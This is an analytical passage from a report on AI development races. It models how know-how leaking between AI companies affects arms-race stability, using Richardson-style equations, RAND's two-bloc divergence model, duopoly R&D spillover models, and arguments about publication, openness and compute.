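*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, assumes much slower convergence. It models competition between two economies with advanced AI, including a parameter for the yearly rate at which a gap in the quality of their technology closes or widens by itself. For closing gaps, the central rate is 0.15, based on the conventional assumption that research becomes obsolete at 15% a year, and the fastest is 0.30. A gap halves in 4.6 years at the central rate and in 2.3 years at the fastest.

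If these rates are used as values of σ, they fit the measured lags only if followers do nearly all their own research. Even at the fastest rate, 0.30, a follower that only copied would be 3.3 years behind. To stay within four months of the leader, a follower would have to make 90% of the leader's progress itself if σ is 0.30, and 95% if σ is 0.15. Followers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably make much less progress than that themselves.

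Sytsma's parameter is broader than σ, though. It also allows for a leader's AI speeding up the leader's own research, so its range extends to a gap that widens by 0.50 a year. A value of −0.30 could therefore combine a σ of 1 with self-reinforcement of 0.7. Sytsma's simulations draw values evenly from the whole range, so the technology gap tends to widen by itself in five out of eight of them.

Still, obsolescence is a poor proxy for leakage. Suppose two companies work in isolation and each doubles the efficiency of its methods every six months. Their old methods become obsolete quickly, but nothing leaks and the proportional gap between them never shrinks. Conversely, in a field where nobody discovers anything new, a follower can learn everything the leader knows without any method becoming obsolete. Another problem is that the 15% figure comes from studies of ordinary industry, where products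 change more slowly than AI models.

The earlier study of AI model sales gives a more relevant rate, 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, because it measures how fast a gap between AI developers closes. That is about twice Sytsma's fastest rate, but it includes causes other than leakage.

The slower rates are easier to defend for whole economies, which Sytsma models, because a country can download a rival's AI model in a day and still take years to reorganise its hospitals and factories around it. For know-how about building AI models, the spending comparison suggests testing values of σ up to at least 2, while keeping values near 0.3 for followers that do most of their own research.

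## What leakage does to stability when reactions are fixed

Estimates of how fast know-how leaks to AI followers are rough, and plausible values of σ range from about 0.3 to 2. The effect of a leak on an arms race depends on its form. Adding each of the three forms to Richardson's equations, a derivation original to this report, gives growth rates for the combined stock and for the lead. The derivation holds reactions fixed, so neither side spends less because its discoveries leak or because it can copy. In practice, leakage probably affects spending in both ways.

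### Adding a leak to the equations

Richardson's restraint coefficient a combines cost fatigue c and forgetting δ. Only the first of these restrains research, so research effort is

R1 = g + k·K2 − c·K1

R2 = g + k·K1 − c·K2

Each stock grows by the side's own research and whatever leaks in, minus what the side forgets. In the flow form, side 1 receives β·R2 and side 2 receives β·R1. Adding and subtracting the two stock equations gives

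dS/dt = (1 + β)·(R1 + R2) − δ·S

dD/dt = (1 − β)·(R1 − R2) − δ·D

Since R1 + R2 = 2g + (k − c)·S and R1 − R2 = −(c + k)·D, the combined stock S has a growth rate of (1 + β)(k − c) − δ, and the lead D has a growth rate of −(1 − β)(c + k) − δ.

The stock form adds θ·K2 to side 1 and θ·K1 to side 2, so k + θ simply replaces k. In the catch-up form only the follower receives anything, namely σ·D:

dS/dt = 2g − (a − k)·S + σ·D

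dD/dt = −(a + k + σ)·D

The term σ·D gives the combined stock a boost that fades as the lead fades, so the stock's long-run rate stays at k − a.

The table uses k = 0.3, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, so a is 0.5, as in the first numerical example. Again, g is 10 and the two sides start with 20 and 10 units. The combined stock settles if the level rate is negative, and the lead shrinks if the gap rate is negative.

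| Leak | Level rate | Gap rate | Combined stock settles at | Lead halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | k − a = −0.20 | −(a + k) = −0.80 | 100 | 10 months |
| Catch-up, σ = 0.4 | k − a = −0.20 | −(a + k + σ) = −1.20 | 100 | 7 months |
| Stock, θ = 0.3 | k + θ − a = +0.10 | −(a + k + θ) = −1.10 | No limit | 8 months |
| Flow, β = 0.5 | (1 + β)(k − c) − δ = −0.15 | −(1 − β)(c + k) − δ = −0.55 | 200 | 15 months |

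Catch-up leakage closes the lead faster but doesn't make the race bigger in the long run, because nothing leaks once the two sides are level. They still approach the same 100 units as before.

Stock leakage also closes the lead faster, but it makes a race that would otherwise have settled double about every seven years. In the equations, it has the same effect as a stronger reaction. Each side's know-how adds to the other's, and the larger stocks then leak more. Escalation begins once θ exceeds a − k, which is 0.2 with these values.

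Flow leakage has the least obvious effect. It doubles the level at which the race settles and makes the lead last longer. The lead lasts longer because the follower does more research than the leader, since it is reacting to a larger rival stock and has a smaller stock of its own to pay for. At the start, the follower's research produces 14 units a year and the leader's 9. The next table shows what each side then receives from the other and how fast its stock grows after forgetting.

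| Leak | Leader receives | Follower receives | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | −8 |
| Catch-up | 0 | 4 | 3 | 15 | −12 |
| Stock | 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 | −11 |
| Flow | 7 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.5 | −5.5 |

When half of all new research leaks, the leader gains more from the follower's extra effort than the follower gains from the leader. If all new research leaked, both sides would gain the same knowledge each year, and the lead would shrink only as fast as they forget. This result might not hold for a follower with a backlog of unread papers, because the flow form covers only new research.

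### How much depends on forgetting

A δ of 0.3 is high if δ represents only forgetting. With δ at 0.05 and the other values unchanged, the combined stock grows without limit in all four cases, at 0.05 a year with no leak or with catch-up, 0.10 with flow leakage and 0.35 with stock leakage. The lead still shrinks in every case, but under flow leakage it now takes more than two years to halve. If companies rarely forget what they know, the level is therefore likely to be unstable even without leakage.

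Without leakage, the split between cost fatigue and forgetting makes no difference, because only their sum appears in the rates. Under flow leakage, the split can reverse leakage's effect on the level. With cost fatigue c at 0.4 and forgetting δ at 0.1, their sum a is still 0.5, but the level rate is −0.25, so the combined stock settles faster than it would without the leak. This happens because cost fatigue exceeds the reaction coefficient. When both stocks grow, total research falls, and leakage magnifies the fall.

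### When know-how speeds up research

Know-how can also help its owner discover more, most directly when a company's models write its code and run its experiments. The simplest way to include this is to add r·K1 to side 1's growth and r·K2 to side 2's. Each unit of know-how then produces r more units a year, and both rates rise by r.

With r at 1.0 and no leak, the combined stock grows at 0.8 a year and the lead at 0.2. Catch-up leakage at σ = 0.4 leaves the combined stock's growth unchanged but makes the lead shrink at 0.2 a year. After five years, a lead of 10 units grows to 27 without the leak and falls below 4 with it. Leakage can therefore restore gap stability without slowing the race. The lead widens only if r exceeds a + k + σ, which is 0.8 without leakage, 1.2 at σ = 0.4 and 2.8 at σ = 2, the higher end of the estimates for AI followers.

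A lead can become less important even as it widens in units. In the example without leakage, the follower starts with half the leader's know-how but has 98% as much as the leader after five years, because both stocks have grown so much. The follower needs about five months to reach the leader's initial 20 units, but is only two months behind when the leader reaches 100 units.

Such a short delay matters if the concern is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a weapon. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors have a reason to acquire it, even if they remain far behind the leader. Export controls and limits on cloud access delay acquisition in this framework, and Sytsma recommends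 using the delay to build defences and to control the other inputs needed to cause harm.

For the leader to pull away in proportion as well as in units, know-how has to raise the growth rate of know-how. In Jones's equation, dK/dt = b·R^p·K^φ, this can happen if AI systems do the research and research effort rises in step with K. Growth is then proportional to K^q, where q = p + φ. If q is above 1, the side with more know-how grows at a faster percentage rate. For a small gap, the ratio between the two sides widens when

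(q − 1)·n > σ

where n is the current growth rate of know-how and σ applies to the proportional gap.

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, n is 2.3. If effort also triples every year and p is 1, φ is about 0.5, as estimated earlier, so q is about 1.5 and the left-hand side is about 1.2. A σ of 2 would be enough to close the gap, but a σ of 0.3 would not. If q stays above 1, however, n keeps rising, and once it reaches 4 a year even a σ of 2 would no longer be enough. These figures are speculative. Efficiency gains of only twofold a year would put q below 1, and effort may not keep pace with know-how, because automated researchers still need compute for their experiments.

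The results also change if only one side has automated its research. Suppose r is 1.0 for the leader, the follower has no automated research, and the other values are those of the main example. Without leakage, the follower ends up with 28% of the leader's know-how, about 26 months behind. Catch-up leakage at σ = 0.4 raises the follower's share to 46% and cuts the delay to 15 months. It also speeds up the whole race, because the leader reacts to a stronger follower. The follower cannot close the gap this way, but it may reach the point where it can automate its own research.

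### Slow reactions

Catch-up leakage closes the gap faster, but it also makes overshooting easier and reduces the delay a race can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the formula by Faria and Martynyuk, leakage at σ = 0.4 replaces a + k with a + k + σ, which lowers the limit on delay from 1.96 years to 1.31.

Faria and Martynyuk found that an earlier analysis of the same equations had put the limit three times too high. They also proved that once the system has passed the limit, lengthening the delay further never restores stability.

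For know-how, the 1.31-year limit is probably too strict. The model delays restraint as well as reaction, but forgetting and research costs restrain a company without it having to wait for news of its rival. If restraint acts at once and only reaction and leakage are delayed, the limit at σ = 0.4 rises to 4.8 years, and without leakage there is no limit. Even this version assumes that a follower keeps copying for a while after drawing level, although a company can't copy what its rival doesn't know. DeepSeek's four-month response to o1 was well within any of these limits. Overshooting is a greater danger with spending, because by the time a company finishes a large data centre, the gap that prompted it may already have closed.

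### Uneven leaks and more competitors

Leakage between real competitors is rarely symmetric. In the stock form, the condition for level stability becomes

(k1 + θ1)·(k2 + θ2) < a1·a2

With a θ of 0.3 in both directions, the left-hand side is 0.36 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so the race escalates. If only side 2 receives the leak, the left-hand side falls to 0.18 and the race slowly settles, with side 2 ahead by 157 units to 114. The leak continues after side 2 has caught up, so this result does not apply to plain copying.

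Uneven flow leakage can also make a lead permanent. In the earlier case of a follower that publishes more, 20% of the leader's research leaks and 60% of the follower's does. If both sides also react to each other, the race settles with the leader at 98 units and the follower at 85, which widens the lead from 10 units to 13. The follower does 40% more research than the leader and still doesn't catch up. Catch-up leakage cannot produce this result, because it always favours whoever is behind.

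Martins (2021) extended Richardson's model to many countries and found that no international system can remain stable for an arbitrary number of actors. Stock leakage lowers the number at which stability fails. If each side has k = 0.1 toward every rival and a = 0.5, five sides can coexist without runaway growth. Adding a leak of θ = 0.05 between every pair reduces the maximum to four.

### What linear equations leave out

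A positive growth rate in these equations implies endless growth, but budgets are limited. Smith notes that an unstable race could in principle end in bankruptcy, and that economists often add income to the equations for this reason. If each side in the stock-leakage example could do at most 20 units of research a year, growth would be a steady 40 units a year instead of exponential. It would still have no upper limit, because leakage offsets forgetting at θ = δ = 0.3.

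Outside influences can also look like a reaction. Smith points out that two countries may both grow exponentially because each is responding to a third. Likewise, two AI companies that are both chasing Google could appear to be reacting to or learning from each other when they aren't.

Self-reinforcement may also change what the sides compete over. Smith describes Brito and Intriligator's argument that increasing returns strengthen the dominant side in its chosen technology, which gives weaker sides a reason to switch to another. A follower that can't match the leader's models might concentrate on robots, cheap deployment or sabotage, which an equation with a single stock leaves out.

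Nonlinear terms also change the effect of delay. In the linear model, swings grow without end once the delay exceeds the limit. Faria and Martynyuk show that some nonlinear terms can make the swings settle into a regular cycle, while others make the loss of balance abrupt. The sign of a growth rate is therefore a better guide to how a race responds to a small disturbance than to how it ends.

### RAND's model of two blocs

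In February 2026, RAND published Sytsma's more detailed model of diverging leads. Sytsma uses it to examine when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work humans can, becomes a "decisive economic advantage". Such a lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model follows gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc. X is the gap in the quality of their AI technology, Z the gap in how widely they use it, and H the gap in their hardware. Each is the difference between two logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. With letters chosen to avoid a clash with the earlier equations, the model reads:

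dX/dt = eX + mX·X + q1·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = eZ + q2·X + mZ·Z − h·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = eH + q3·Y + mH·H

The e terms represent a temporary head start. Each m describes how a gap affects its own growth, so a negative mX means the technology gap closes by itself through diffusion, and a positive mX means better AI speeds up the leader's own progress. The coefficient q1 represents learning from use, q2 the wider use that better technology allows, and q3 the hardware that extra income pays for, where Y is the income gap. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the bottleneck h brings use back down, and the leader learns only from what it can run.

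Take the case in which hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. After the head start has faded, gaps in technology and use shrink to zero only if

mX + mZ < 0

mX·mZ − q1·q2 > 0

Mathematicians call these the trace and determinant conditions. The trace condition requires the two gaps, on balance, to tend to close by themselves. The determinant condition limits the feedback between them.

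That loop is the deployment flywheel. A leader with better AI uses it more widely, and the additional use generates data and experience that improve the AI. The flywheel outweighs diffusion when q1·q2 exceeds mX·mZ, even if both gaps would close on their own. For example, if mX and mZ are −0.2 and both q coefficients are 0.9, q1·q2 is 0.81 and mX·mZ is only 0.04. The gaps then grow at 0.7 a year for as long as hardware lasts.

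When hardware runs short, a different loop takes over. The leader spends its higher income on hardware, which allows more use and more learning. With fast-adjusting investment, and with q3 too small to outweigh the natural decay of the hardware gap, this loop causes divergence if

q1·q3 > mX·(mH + q3)

A shortage of chips can protect a rich leader, although it also slows the leader down. Slow investment delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful, it does not affect whether the technology gap widens.

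Faster leakage makes both loops much harder to sustain. Sytsma draws q1 and q2 evenly from 0 to 1. With mZ in the middle of its range and a central diffusion rate of 0.15, the flywheel condition holds for about 85% of pairs. The condition would hold for about 19% if the technology gap closed at a rate of 2. At that rate, with mH also at its midpoint, the hardware loop could not run away for any values of q1 and q3 in Sytsma's range. These lower figures are more relevant to AI companies than to the whole economies that Sytsma models.

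### Archetypes

Sytsma illustrates the model with archetypes that all begin with a six-month head start. The text refers to five archetypes but defines only four.

| Archetype | mX | q1 | q2 | q3 | Income gap over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Closes quickly |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Widens rapidly |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Widens to a comparable size |
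| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Persists but stays bounded |

The stable gap depends on scarce hardware. When hardware is the constraint, q1·q3 is 0.01, which is below the 0.015 on the other side of the condition, so the gap eventually closes. If hardware were plentiful, the gap would diverge, because q1·q2 is 0.08 and mX·mZ is only 0.0225. Relieving a chip shortage could therefore turn a limited lead into a growing one.

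### Four thousand simulated races

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of four head starts, from three to 24 months, and two speeds of investment. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma drew their values evenly from wide ranges. Sytsma counted a run as convergent if it passed the stability tests, and singled out the divergent runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

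About 21% of all runs converged and 79% diverged. About half reached the hundredfold gap. That share was 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment, and 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. Between 20% and 24% of runs converged in every group, so a longer head start made divergence more severe but hardly more common. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

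Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the cases where the gap reached a hundredfold. Sytsma reports a median time to that gap of about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years through accumulation alone. Only 82 runs took the slower route, and 80 of them relied on the hardware loop. A flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage before the gap gets that large.

These shares depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is. In five out of eight runs, the technology gap widens by itself, and none of these runs can pass the stability tests within those ranges. At most 37.5% of all runs could therefore have converged. Of the runs in which the gap tends to close, more than half did converge.

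The upper limit of 0.50 that Sytsma sets for mX also depends on an assumption about leakage. Sytsma starts from a doubling of software efficiency every six months, or growth of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this gain matters for technology quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of that half after diffusion and imitation, which gives about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and the technology gap would widen by itself in 41% of runs. The share of runs that diverge therefore depends heavily on how much know-how the leader can keep.

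### Intervening after the lead appears

Sytsma also reran the hundredfold cases with one of two policies starting once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Policy, medium strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
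|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 15% |

At its strongest, denial avoided the gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. The two groups also differ partly because the modelled policy is small. Medium denial lowers mX by 0.04, which is too little to reverse a self-reinforcing rate of, say, 0.3. A policy that greatly increased leakage from the leader might reverse it, but Sytsma did not test one.

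### The model's main limits

Sytsma's model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, although according to an appendix, dropping this assumption doesn't rule out decisive advantage. The model also assumes that innovation is smooth, with constant coefficients, and it leaves out allies, trade in goods and loss of control over AI systems. A large income gap does not by itself give the leader military power.

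Of these simplifications, the constant rate of diffusion matters most for leakage. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. Such strengthening seems plausible for know-how, since a follower far behind has more to copy, although it may also lack the skill and chips to use it. The model combines papers, job moves and all other channels in a single rate, so it can't show what closing one channel would do.

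The model also has no counterpart to Richardson's k, because the follower doesn't increase its research in response to the leader's advantage, except in the policy experiments. The model tracks only gaps, so growth common to both blocs cancels out. It therefore cannot distinguish two blocs that converge while both accelerate dangerously from two that converge and slow down.

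## How leakage changes the will to invest, publish and keep secrets

In practice, leakage changes how companies react to each other. A company that expects rivals to copy a discovery gains less from making it, so it may spend less on research or hide the results. A company that can learn from a rival may do less research of its own, or do more so that it can use what it learns. The constants g and k in Richardson's equations therefore depend on how much know-how leaks.

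### Two firms in one market

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models how leakage affects research by two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first does research, which lowers its own unit cost by R and, through leakage, its rival's by β·R. Then it decides how much to produce. In the example below, the highest price any buyer would pay is 10 above the original unit cost, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit on the market (b = 1), and research costs R² (γR²/2 with γ = 2).

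Firm 1's unit cost falls by R1 + β·R2 and firm 2's by R2 + β·R1. When both firms choose their best output, firm 1 sells

q1 = [10 + 2(R1 + β·R2) − (R2 + β·R1)]/3 = [10 + (2 − β)·R1 + (2β − 1)·R2]/3

Firm 2's research lowers its own costs, which takes customers from firm 1, but part of the cost reduction leaks and lowers firm 1's costs too. If the share that leaks, β, is below one half, firm 1 loses more than it gains and sells less. It then does less research, because a lower unit cost is worth less to a firm that sells less. If β is above one half, firm 1 sells more and does more research, so the two firms' research efforts reinforce each other.

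Firm 1's profit is q1² − R1², which is highest when R1 = (2 − β)·q1/3. When both firms do this, each chooses

R = 10·(2 − β)/(9 − (2 − β)(1 + β))

| β | Research if the rival does none | Change per unit of rival's research | Research per firm | Total cost reduction per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | −0.40 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 14.8 |
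| 1 | 1.25 | +0.13 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 16.3 |

When everything leaks between two firms, each does half as much research as it would with no leakage. Their costs still fall by the same amount, because each firm also gets the other's results. Costs fall furthest when half of each firm's cost reduction leaks to the other.

The second and third columns correspond loosely to g and k, because these firms choose once and respond to each other's research, whereas the sides in Richardson's model respond to stocks built up over years. Leakage lowers g, since each firm has less reason to do research for its own sake, and raises k from −0.40 to +0.13.

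Richardson expected k to be positive because he had frightened states in mind. A company may instead invest less when its rival grows stronger, since it then has a smaller market in which to recover its research costs.

### Cheaper progress and a weaker motive

Michael Spence's 1984 paper described how leakage weakens each firm's motive to do research but also lowers what the industry has to spend for a given improvement. In his example, reducing each firm's costs by 2.86 requires each firm to spend 8.2 on research with no leakage and 2.0 with complete leakage. Spence argued that subsidies could restore the motive while keeping the saving.

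Firms could also choose their research levels jointly while still competing for customers. By d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas, this would cut each firm's research from 2.86 to 1.25 if nothing leaks, but raise it from 1.43 to 4.00 if everything does. AI companies that coordinated their research purely for profit might therefore do less research if they guard their know-how well and more if it leaks freely.

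The two-firm model leaves out absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this capacity gives a firm more reason to do research when there is more to learn from rivals. In the earlier formula, a firm with research output R1 absorbs a share R1/(R1 + 3) of the leak. At R1 = 3, an extra unit of research adds about 1.17 units of know-how if the rival's leak amounts to 2 units a year, and 1.5 if it amounts to 6. The rival's research makes the firm's own research more productive, which raises k. Aghion and Jaravel also note that absorptive capacity can make firms' research efforts complementary.

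Leakage has a clearer effect on the incentive to do research when knowledge flows in one direction than when it flows in both. It gives a follower with few secrets more reason to do research, and a leader with little to learn from its rivals less reason. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably face both incentives, and neither model determines which is stronger.

### When a weaker reaction steadies the race

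If each side's reaction to its rival's strength (k) stays fixed, stock leakage (θ) makes a race less stable because k + θ replaces k in the stability condition. If k falls as θ rises, the race becomes more stable only when k falls by more than θ rises. In the main example k is 0.3, so a θ of 0.1 would have to push k below 0.2. A θ of 0.3 would have to push k below zero, meaning each side would cut its research in response to a stronger rival.

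Even then, any fall in k large enough to steady the level has the drawback of making a lead last longer than it would without leakage, because in the stock form the lead shrinks at the rate a + k + θ.

Catch-up leakage avoids this conflict. The level depends only on k − a, so any fall in k makes it steadier, and the lead still closes faster as long as k falls by less than σ. With σ at 0.4 and k falling from 0.3 to 0.1, the combined stock approaches its limit at 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, and the lead shrinks at 1.0 a year instead of 0.8. Flow leakage with β at 0.5 is an intermediate case, in which the level becomes steadier if k falls below about 0.27, but the lead lasts longer.

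In both models of research incentives, however, leakage raises k. It discourages only g, the research a company would do regardless of what its rival has. A lower g lowers the level at which a race settles, 2g/(a − k), but doesn't affect whether it settles. An AI race with leakage could therefore involve less research and still be unstable.

### If every company published at once

Less research is a loss to society in the two-firm model, but it may be a gain if research is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. The model fixes safety research at 5% of compute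 and excludes revenue from customers along the way.

A company slows down if one more month of delay reduces the total hazard by more than a certain hurdle. For companies that set a common pace, the hurdle is i, the monthly discount rate. For N companies that choose separately, it is

N·i + κ·(N − 1)·s

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, i at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and s at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the common one. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of it. Another 0.5 points arise because a company that slows down alone bears the full delay but reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

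Now let every company publish all its capability findings immediately, so that they all work from one shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, and the contest disappears. One company's extra research brings everyone's finish forward and adds to everyone's hazard in the same proportion, 1/N. The log of its payoff changes by

(1/N)·(i × months saved − hazard added)

The factor 1/N doesn't affect the sign, so each company stops at the same point as it would under a common rule. The table gives Gan's results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

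| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, with contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule or full publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the 75% and the 18 months in advance, then chose κ so that companies would race at 50%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

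The result also depends on the assumption that delay makes AI safer, which holds in the model because safety knowledge accumulates month by month. If that knowledge didn't accumulate, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

All the companies must also take the danger seriously, because full publication removes the reward for getting ahead but doesn't let cautious companies restrain a confident one. If one company saw no danger, it would put the maximum 95% of its compute into research. By Gan's formula for the shared frontier, it would then complete the period in about 21 months, even if the other two stopped all research.

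Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of the ideal. Companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A four-month head start, for example, would raise a company's chance of winning from 33% to 40% at Gan's value of κ. The model does not include foreign rivals, who may matter most because publication would help them catch up without giving them the same reason to slow down.

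In the model, when the companies are nearly level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the rest of each company's stake, where N is the number of companies. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times the rest of the stake. Gan assumes it is exactly three times, so the others don't respond to a slight slowdown. If one company cuts its research share all the way to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

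### Who would choose to publish

Gan assumes publication and does not explain why a company would publish. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat it as a choice. In their model, a company that opens its work progresses with outside help, such as bug fixes, extensions and easier recruitment, but its rivals also progress by using what it released. Each company cares about its own position minus that of its strongest competitor, so it opens its work only if its gain exceeds the rise in the strongest competitor's position.

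In this example, three companies have 20, 10 and 9 units of know-how, and any company that opens its work gains 2 units from the community. If the leader opens its work, the second company gains 5 units. The leader's lead over the second company falls from 10 units to 7, so it stays closed. If the last company opens its work, the second company gains 4 units, but the leader gains only 1 because it already knows most of the material. The last company's distance to the leader falls from 11 units to 10, so it is willing to open its work even though doing so helps its nearest rival more than itself.

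Mladenovic and colleagues also conclude that late or weak competitors can gain from openness without strengthening a distant leader much. This is consistent with openness among Chinese developers and secrecy at most leading American ones. It also fits Alibaba's decision to withhold its largest model in 2025, if the company then thought it had more to lose. But their model leaves out revenue, misuse, government policy and the help that developers short of chips get when others host their models.

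The companies can also open their work partially, for instance by releasing weights without training data. When the model includes that option, there is always at least one combination of choices that no company wants to change alone, though it may be far from full publication. The leader's discoveries matter most for a shared frontier, but the leader has the least reason to contribute them, so Gan's ideal would probably need an enforceable agreement.

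### Openness and the option to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom took a less favourable view of publication. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier. Bostrom imagines that a control mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of an advanced AI is ready. A leader with rivals close behind could lose its lead by building the mechanism, or by running a safe version of the system that is a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With more developers near the frontier, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

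Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether companies must share the next discovery. In Gan's model they must, so a company that carries on while others pause gains no advantage. In Bostrom's, a company can use what others have published and keep its own final steps secret. Current practice is closer to Bostrom's case, since no leading company has to publish anything about its methods.

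Bostrom also gives reasons in favour of openness. Openness makes a small group less likely to control advanced AI, and it lets outside researchers spot dangers that a developer would prefer to overlook. Competitors who expect to share the benefits have less reason to put speed before safety.

Methods published long before AI becomes dangerous would have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A developer could publish now and stop later, but if it can stop at any time, its promise to share the benefits is not credible. OpenAI's founders, for example, made openness part of its brand, but in 2023 the company withheld nearly all the technical details of GPT-4.

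### Does leakage make racing pointless?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its pursuers. A simple version of their argument is that because know-how leaks, no lead lasts, so racing for one is pointless.

There is good evidence that know-how leaks, but how fast it leaks is uncertain. Follower companies seem to make much more progress than their own spending alone would produce. In an erratum to the 1988 paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that the leakage rate, β, depends on the kind of research, the product and the way firms organise their cooperation, and suggested modelling it as something firms influence. Basic research tends to leak more than applied development. A leader that believes its know-how leaks also has a reason to hide it, which can reduce the leakage.

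A lead can last even when methods leak, because compute doesn't leak. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and a method that makes each unit four times as effective, while the follower has 100 units and a method that makes each twice as effective. The leader's effective compute is 20 times the follower's. If the follower learns everything the leader knows, the ratio falls to ten and stays there until the follower gets more chips. This may be the usual situation near the frontier, where compute accounted for most of the performance of the best models up to early 2025. Arbel and Tokson largely accept this point, and think a durable American lead may come from chip design, data centres and electricity.

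Racing may still be worthwhile even if no lead lasts, because a lead of a few months may be enough if AI speeds up research. Suppose a company is four months ahead when its AI systems quadruple its pace of research, and its rival acquires equally good systems four months later. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 16. If efficiency used to double every six months, the leader's efficiency advantage grows from 1.6-fold to 6.3-fold. The rival then moves just as fast and is still four months behind, but those four months now contain much more progress.

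Gan's scenario contains a similar effect. AI research accelerates so much that the second half of the capability range takes about three of the 18 months. A company four months behind would have covered only about 41% of the range when the leader finished.

Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would need exponential returns to create a durable lead, but diminishing returns are normal in technology. Shortages of hardware and electricity would also slow the leader, and rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that the leader must pull away forever, but it is less convincing if a temporary advantage is enough to do lasting harm to a rival or to secure scarce chips. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could turn a military lead into lasting victory only by conquering or disabling its competitor, which they consider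 catastrophic and immoral. A rival that fears such an attack may still think it has to keep up.

Racing can also be each side's best choice even when both know it makes them worse off. In the two-firm example without leakage, each firm earns 10.2 when both compete in research. If both limited their research to 1.25 units, each would earn 12.5. But if only one firm did so, its rival would raise its research to 3.5 units and earn 15.3, leaving the restrained firm with 7.4.

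The simple argument therefore fails to predict behaviour, but it is much more useful as advice about how much to sacrifice for a lead. A better method that gives a lead of only months justifies giving up less safety than one that gives a lead of decades. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can help to create one, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat. Such talk raises k in Richardson's model.

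### Moving the race to compute

Leakage gives a company that wants a lead a reason to shift money from methods to chips. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 units of compute and a method that makes each unit four times as effective. For the same money, one of them could either buy 50% more compute or make its method 50% more effective. Either would raise its effective compute from 4,000 units to 6,000. But if its rival copies the better method, both companies have 6,000, whereas buying chips leaves the rival at 4,000.

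The company with the most compute may still want to invest in better training methods even if they leak. Bostrom compares this company to a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from the ore it owns even if competitors copy the technique. Similarly, a company with many chips can profit from a better training method that everyone knows.

More spending on compute would make AI competition more like the arms races Richardson studied and raise the risk of overshooting. Bostrom adds that compute follows existing wealth and power more closely than algorithmic breakthroughs do, and that governments can control it more easily. The current rise in compute spending doesn't prove that leakage has shifted investment toward compute, because larger training runs would be worthwhile even if nothing leaked.

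### What secrecy costs

A company can reduce leakage by telling its researchers only what they need to know, but its own teams then learn less from each other. If ten teams each make one discovery a year and share everything, each team can build on ten. If each team sees only half of the others' discoveries, it can build on an average of 5.5.

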